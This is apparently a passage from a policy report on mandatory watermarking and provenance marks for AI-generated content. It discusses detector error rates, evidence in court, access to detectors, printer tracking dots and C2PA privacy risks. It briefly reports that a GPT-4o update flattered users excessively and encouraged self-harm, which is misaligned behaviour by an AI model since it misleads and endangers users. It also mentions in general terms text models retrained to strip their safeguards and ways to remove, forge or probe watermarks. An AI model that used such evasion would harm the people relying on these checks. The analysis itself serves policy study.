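The clearest evidence concerns child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic versions of it. Marks added by commercial providers will therefore miss much of this material.

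The evidence is thinner for other harms. WITNESS says that people often use open-weight models to make some of the most harmful AI content, but gives no figures. Casper and colleagues found thousands of text models retrained to disable their safeguards, and cite research on variants built for malicious tasks. This shows that such models are easy to get, but not how much damage people have done with them or how much of that damage they could have done with a commercial service.

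Services run by large companies also produce harmful content. In January 2026 Tech Policy Press ran a podcast about a "mass digital undressing spree" involving the chatbot Grok. Fact-checkers traced the fake pictures of Nicolás Maduro, Shabana Mahmood and the Riyadh tower to Google's or OpenAI's tools. But they could identify those tools only by finding their watermarks, and they usually could not have traced a similar picture from an unmarked model. Counting only traced cases therefore exaggerates the share of fake pictures that come from commercial services.

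No published count shows how much AI fraud, intimate imagery or disinformation comes from open-weight models and how much from commercial services. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add. Until someone measures this, estimates of the share of harm that a marking duty could reach are mostly guesses, except for child abuse material, where the share is probably low.

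### Where the comparison with bombs and guns fails

Other detectability mandates have also had to cope with unmarked sources, which can account for most of one kind of crime and little of another. Very few American bombings in the mid-1990s involved commercial high explosives, whereas most of the guns that police submit for tracing still come from the commercial trade. Unmarked sources seem to matter more for synthetic child abuse material, as they did for the bombings, and may matter less for misleading pictures that people make casually with a popular chatbot, as with the guns.

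The comparison fails because a model is much easier to copy. A person who mixes an explosive at home has to find ingredients and risk an accident every time, and a gun kit makes one gun. A model is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing, and each copy can produce any number of outputs.

One skilled person can remove a model's mark and share the altered version, which others can then use without that skill. A test of how much effort removal takes will overstate the protection if it assumes that every user has to make that effort. Serial numbers on guns are different because each one has to be ground off separately, so making them harder to remove slows down everyone who tries. Printable gun designs are a closer comparison because they also spread as files, but each gun still needs a printer, materials and time.

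Copying also makes a release very hard to undo. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have withdrawn gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in the same way. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. Regulators can stop companies from selling unmarked gun kits and wait for the existing stock to run down, but waiting would not remove unmarked models, because they do not wear out.

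A downloaded model can become outdated, so a marking duty for new models has some value. Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the leading commercial ones, which gives users who want better results a reason to keep downloading newer versions. The largest models also need expensive computers, and many people use them through companies that the EU's duty covers. This helps less with pictures, because Stable Diffusion, one of the models people commonly use for deepfakes, runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

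## What a detected mark proves and whom marking exposes

Suppose the police find Claude's watermark in an anonymous threatening letter. They have good evidence that Claude processed the text, but they still don't know who used Claude, what that person intended or whether anyone came to harm. The watermark may even be there because the victim used Claude to translate the letter into English.

### What a reading supports

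*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that a watermark detector returns a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would match the key at least as well as the tested text by chance. A p-value of 0.001 is easily misread as a one-in-a-thousand chance that a person wrote the text. The paper describes a hypothetical professor who hears that an essay is 68 percent likely to contain AI text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated.

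Even when a mark is certainly present, it does not prove that Claude wrote the text as it stands. Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", because Claude may only have edited or translated someone else's work, and people may change the result afterwards. Someone could have added a threat to a harmless letter that Claude wrote, or forged the watermark. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg adds that a person may still have contributed substantially to a watermarked text. According to Anthropic, the watermark also has no bearing on who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

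A missing mark is usually weaker evidence than a detected one. Suppose an editor thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or AI-generated, and half of all AI-generated pictures come from systems whose marks her detector can read. If the detector catches 90 percent of those pictures, it misses 55 percent of all AI-generated pictures. Finding no mark then lowers the chance that the picture is AI-generated from 50 percent to only about 36 percent.

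### Screening a million documents or checking one

How much to trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of tested items that carry the mark. Suppose a platform runs a detector on one million documents, and the detector finds 90 percent of marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of unmarked ones.

| Share marked | Marked documents | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
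|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | About nine in ten |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | About one in twelve |

The detector is equally good in both rows. The second row has far fewer marked documents to find, but slightly more unmarked ones to flag by mistake. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then

share of flags that are correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

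A platform in the second situation should not delete or label documents automatically, because eleven out of twelve flags would be wrong. It could still use the flags to choose about 1,100 documents for people to examine. For nine in ten flags to be correct, it would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 while still detecting as many marked documents. In the earlier green-list example, a threshold that strict would miss about half of marked 200-token texts.

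A flag is more likely to be correct when an examiner checks a single file that they already had reason to suspect. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a document is marked by 0.9/0.001, or 900. If a teacher has grounds to think an essay has a one in ten chance of being marked, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 100:1, so the essay almost certainly carries the mark. With a base rate of 0.01 percent, the same flag raises the odds only to about 1:11.

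The teacher needs grounds other than the detector's result, such as a sudden change in the student's style. A university would overstate its evidence if it screened every essay and then presented one flagged essay as if it had tested no others. Running the same detector on the essay again would not help, since it would normally give the same result.

These calculations also require a known false positive rate, which Anthropic did not give when it explained its text watermark. United Nations University argues that false positives on human writing are less likely than people might expect, because marked texts make up a small part of everything a model could plausibly write. This is a fair point about long texts, but the actual rate depends on the threshold the provider chooses.

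A watermark that identified the user would need a much lower false positive rate. Suppose the detector compares a text with a separate code for each of a million accounts. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent per code, an unmarked text would match about 1,000 accounts by chance. Keeping the overall rate at 0.1 percent would require a rate of about one in a billion per code. In the green-list example, an average marked text reaches that level at 400 tokens, compared with a little over 100 for 0.1 percent. Susser and colleagues likewise consider personal marks much less realistic in text than in images or video.

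### Measuring how much AI content there is

Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content a collection contains than to judging single items. They compare this to testing wastewater to track a disease in a community instead of testing each resident.

Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays with a poor detector that finds half of marked essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If 2,000 essays carry the mark, the detector will flag 1,000 of them and 400 unmarked ones. Accusing all 1,400 students would be indefensible, but the university can still estimate the total:

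share marked = (share flagged − f) / (d − f) = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.2

If the share seems too high, the university can change how it assesses students without accusing anyone. Students also have less reason to remove the mark if it can't get them into trouble. But the estimate is accurate only if the two error rates are. If students edit their essays more heavily than the detector's testers did, it will find fewer than half of the marked essays, and the university will underestimate how many there are. The detector will also miss text from systems whose marks it can't read.

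### Marks as evidence in court

Courts are better equipped than most universities to handle an uncertain detection result. Susser and colleagues point out that courts routinely consider statistical evidence, which lawyers have to explain and experts can contest before a judge. They add that courts can give forensic evidence too much weight.

The McFillin trial is a good model for using marks as evidence because the prosecution did not rely on taggants alone. The National Research Council had doubts about newer taggants because they had undergone too little testing and peer review, and AI watermarks would face the same doubts. A defendant would want to know the detector's error rate on similar text, how the company chose the detection threshold and how many other files the investigators had tested.

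Secrecy makes those questions harder to answer. If a provider keeps its key and detector secret, the defence's expert can't repeat the test independently. The signed record that the EU's code requires on request shows which file someone tested and when, but not how often the detector is wrong.

### Who may use a detector

If only a few people can use a detector, the public can't check what it sees. But wide access helps people who want to defeat the mark. Researchers call this the "detection dilemma". According to Susser and colleagues, even someone who sees only a detector's answers may learn how to get around it if they see enough of them. In most current schemes, the detector needs the same key as the generator, so anyone who got a copy of the detector could forge the mark. Researchers are working on schemes that separate detecting from marking, but it is uncertain whether these will be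 practical, and theoretical results suggest that their marks will not be very robust.

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives another reason for letting companies restrict access to detectors for free-form text: the results may be unreliable and mislead people. Companies that do so must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations. The restriction is meant to last only until more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

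Anthropic has taken this route with its text detector, which is in private preview. Organisations have to apply for access. Besides the groups in the code, Anthropic admits selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. It plans to widen access over time.

These restrictions keep a weak test away from people who would misread it, but they can also be unfair, because a university can apply to use the detector and a student it accuses probably can't. The university should at least give the student the signed record of the result and let an independent expert repeat the test.

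Checking a file can also expose the person who checks it. A reporter who uploads an unpublished photograph reveals which story she is working on, which is a good reason for the code's rule against keeping submitted files. The code also encourages companies to accept a derivative of the file that does not reveal its contents. Companies may still keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. Without any such records, a company would struggle to notice someone testing thousands of altered copies to find the detector's weaknesses.

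### The yellow dots in colour printers

Colour laser printers are the nearest precedent for hidden marks in the output of a general-purpose tool. Many print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page, including school newsletters as well as forged banknotes.

*Tracking dots in printers* (ohuiginn, 2016) pieces together a history that was secret for years, mainly from government documents. In the early 1990s, European central banks feared that cheap colour printing would let ordinary people forge banknotes, and manufacturers feared that governments would restrict their machines. A Japanese trade association proposed what it called a "voluntary arrangement", which seems to have begun in 1993.

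The arrangement worked much like a gun trace. Each year the manufacturers sent a list of their codes to the association, which compiled them for the police. An investigator scanned a forged note and used software called BITMAP to identify the printer's manufacturer. The manufacturer then identified the individual machine free of charge. By 1998 about 23 countries were receiving the software.

In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers by comparing test pages that its supporters had sent in. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that the dots gave the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Xerox had indicated that only the US Secret Service could read the code, but an EFF technologist, an intern and two volunteers worked it out. An AI provider that relies on keeping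 its watermark secret also risks having outsiders decode it.

The dots also show how the use of a mark can spread. The Secret Service called them "strictly a countermeasure to prevent illegal activity specific to counterfeiting" (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code*, 2017). But the dots were on every page, and the technology did not limit their use to banknotes. By 2007, according to ohuiginn, the European police agency Europol was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros.

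EFF's main objection was that the dots made anonymous publishing harder. Its lawyer Lee Tien gave the example of samizdat, the underground literature of the Soviet Union, whose writers relied on plain paper to stay anonymous. The serial number in a dot pattern can lead to the printer's owner if the manufacturer or shop kept a record of the sale, even though the pattern doesn't contain anyone's name.

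No law required the dots, limited how governments could use them, or stopped manufacturers from dropping them or letting customers opt out. Schneier relayed these points in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014). In *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* (2008), Franco Frattini, the commissioner who had earlier shown interest in explosives taggants, told a member of the European Parliament that he knew of no specific law on the practice. He added that tracking might violate the rights to privacy and data protection if it allowed someone to identify individuals.

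The best-known case involving the dots shows how easily their role can be overstated. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a leaked report from the US National Security Agency. The scanned pages still carried dots showing they were printed on 9 May at 6:20 p.m., according to CBS News. The FBI arrested a contractor, Reality Winner, and many people assumed the dots had identified her. But EFF noted that the affidavit behind her arrest did not mention them. An internal audit had found that only six people had printed the report, and Fortune (2017) considered the traces Winner left on her work computers far more revealing. Her employer's logs could identify her even if the dots played no part.

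A time stamp can also expose a fraud without threatening anyone's legitimate privacy. In 2025, collectors found dots on supposed mid-1990s prototypes of Pokémon cards, which showed that someone had printed them in 2024.

EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* advises people to assume that all recent colour laser printers add some tracking code, visible or not. The AI marking laws are at least public, and lawmakers debated them before they took effect. But investigators can still put a mark to new uses unless the law limits what they may use it for.

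### Names in provenance records

A signed record can reveal more than printer dots do, including a person's name. In July 2026 WITNESS, the human rights group that wanted stronger rules for open-weight models, published the report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. One of its seven scenarios, quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), concerns a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require software that supports C2PA. She enters her name and email address when she installs it, and by default the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad without giving her name, but the file contains it.

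The scenario is invented, so it does not show how often such accidents happen. But they are easy to imagine, because people rarely inspect a file's metadata before sending it. WITNESS's earlier assessment, *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, cited the software entrepreneur John McAfee's case as the best-known accidental release of metadata.

C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, replies that nobody has to include sensitive information and that, since version 2.0, the assertions it controls can't contain explicit personal identifiers. That is a good safeguard, but it would not have protected the filmmaker, whose details came from a separate identity extension. Software makers could prevent this accident by leaving the extension off until a user turns it on.

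WITNESS also worries that a government could require journalists to register with an authority before their work can carry verified credentials. A government could do this without changing the C2PA specification. In the near term, WITNESS thinks the more likely danger is a well-meaning regulator who requires credentials without understanding what information they can carry.

The risk grows as provenance records spread beyond AI content. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024) opposes compulsory AI labels and recommends voluntary C2PA records for all digital content. This would avoid singling out AI, but it would attach records to the work of more people who never use AI. If most honest photographs carried a record, a photographer who left it out for safety might look suspicious.

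Signers can get some of the benefit of signing without giving their names. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer documenting human rights abuses who wants to prove she works for a particular news agency without revealing who she is. The agency may not want to be able to identify her either, since a government could force it to disclose her name. Paquin explores methods ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. With full anonymity, though, the agency might be unable to find out which photographer had signed a fake.

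### Complaints from lawful users

Many Anthropic users were upset when the company explained its text watermark in August 2026. Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn it off. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, had no sympathy for people who feared they could no longer cheat, but he worried about those who use AI reasonably, including non-native English speakers and some disabled people. A watermark shows only whether AI was involved, not how it was used, and he expects people hostile to AI to treat any involvement as cheating.

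This could happen even if the detector never made a mistake. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry the watermark because Claude chose the words. A classmate who gets every idea from Claude but writes the sentences himself will hand in an essay without a watermark, so the mark would cast more suspicion on the student who did more of the thinking.

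Masnick also objects that Anthropic marks all text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked, although the EU's code does not demand transparency for such text. He accepts that separating these uses would be difficult. The EU separately requires certain published AI text to be labelled, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for it. But the invisible watermark may remain in the reviewed text, and a reader with a detector would not know about the review.

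The limits on access reduce this danger for now, because most would-be accusers can't use Anthropic's detector, but they don't protect people whose universities or employers can. Those institutions need a rule that a positive reading is only a reason to ask how someone used AI.

Some critics asked why people outside Europe should have their text marked to satisfy a European law. Raschka thought Anthropic could have marked text only for EU users, but reports the reply that a provider can't know where a text will end up when it generates it. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, accepting that unmarked text generated elsewhere may end up there.

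Providers and the EU's code handle privacy better. Claude's watermark carries no user data, and Anthropic says its signed records don't include identifying information either. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* tells companies not to put privacy-sensitive information in the optional, richer metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. It encourages them to keep any such information in a separate field, which should make it easier to remove a name without losing the AI mark.

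The code also requires companies that keep logs to respect media freedom and the protection of journalists' sources, and it creates no general commitment to log or monitor what users ask for. These limits on logging matter more than what the watermark contains, because investigators can trace even an anonymous watermark to a provider whose logs identify the user.

### Anonymity and compelled speech

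A marking duty also raises free speech questions, because the government requires a company to add information to material that people publish. Two American rulings on other kinds of disclosure suggest which marking duties a court might uphold.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisement to warn clients that they might owe costs. It reasoned that an advertiser has little interest in withholding factual and uncontroversial information. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

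A hidden mark that shows only that AI was involved is closer to the lawyer's warning, although AI output includes novels and political arguments as well as advertising. A user could object that the mark makes readers distrust accurate work, as Lisinska and Castro feared labels would. The government could answer that a distortion-free watermark does not change the message and that people remain free to write without AI. That answer would not justify a law that required authors to attach their names, because such a law would take away the anonymity the court protected in the leaflet case.
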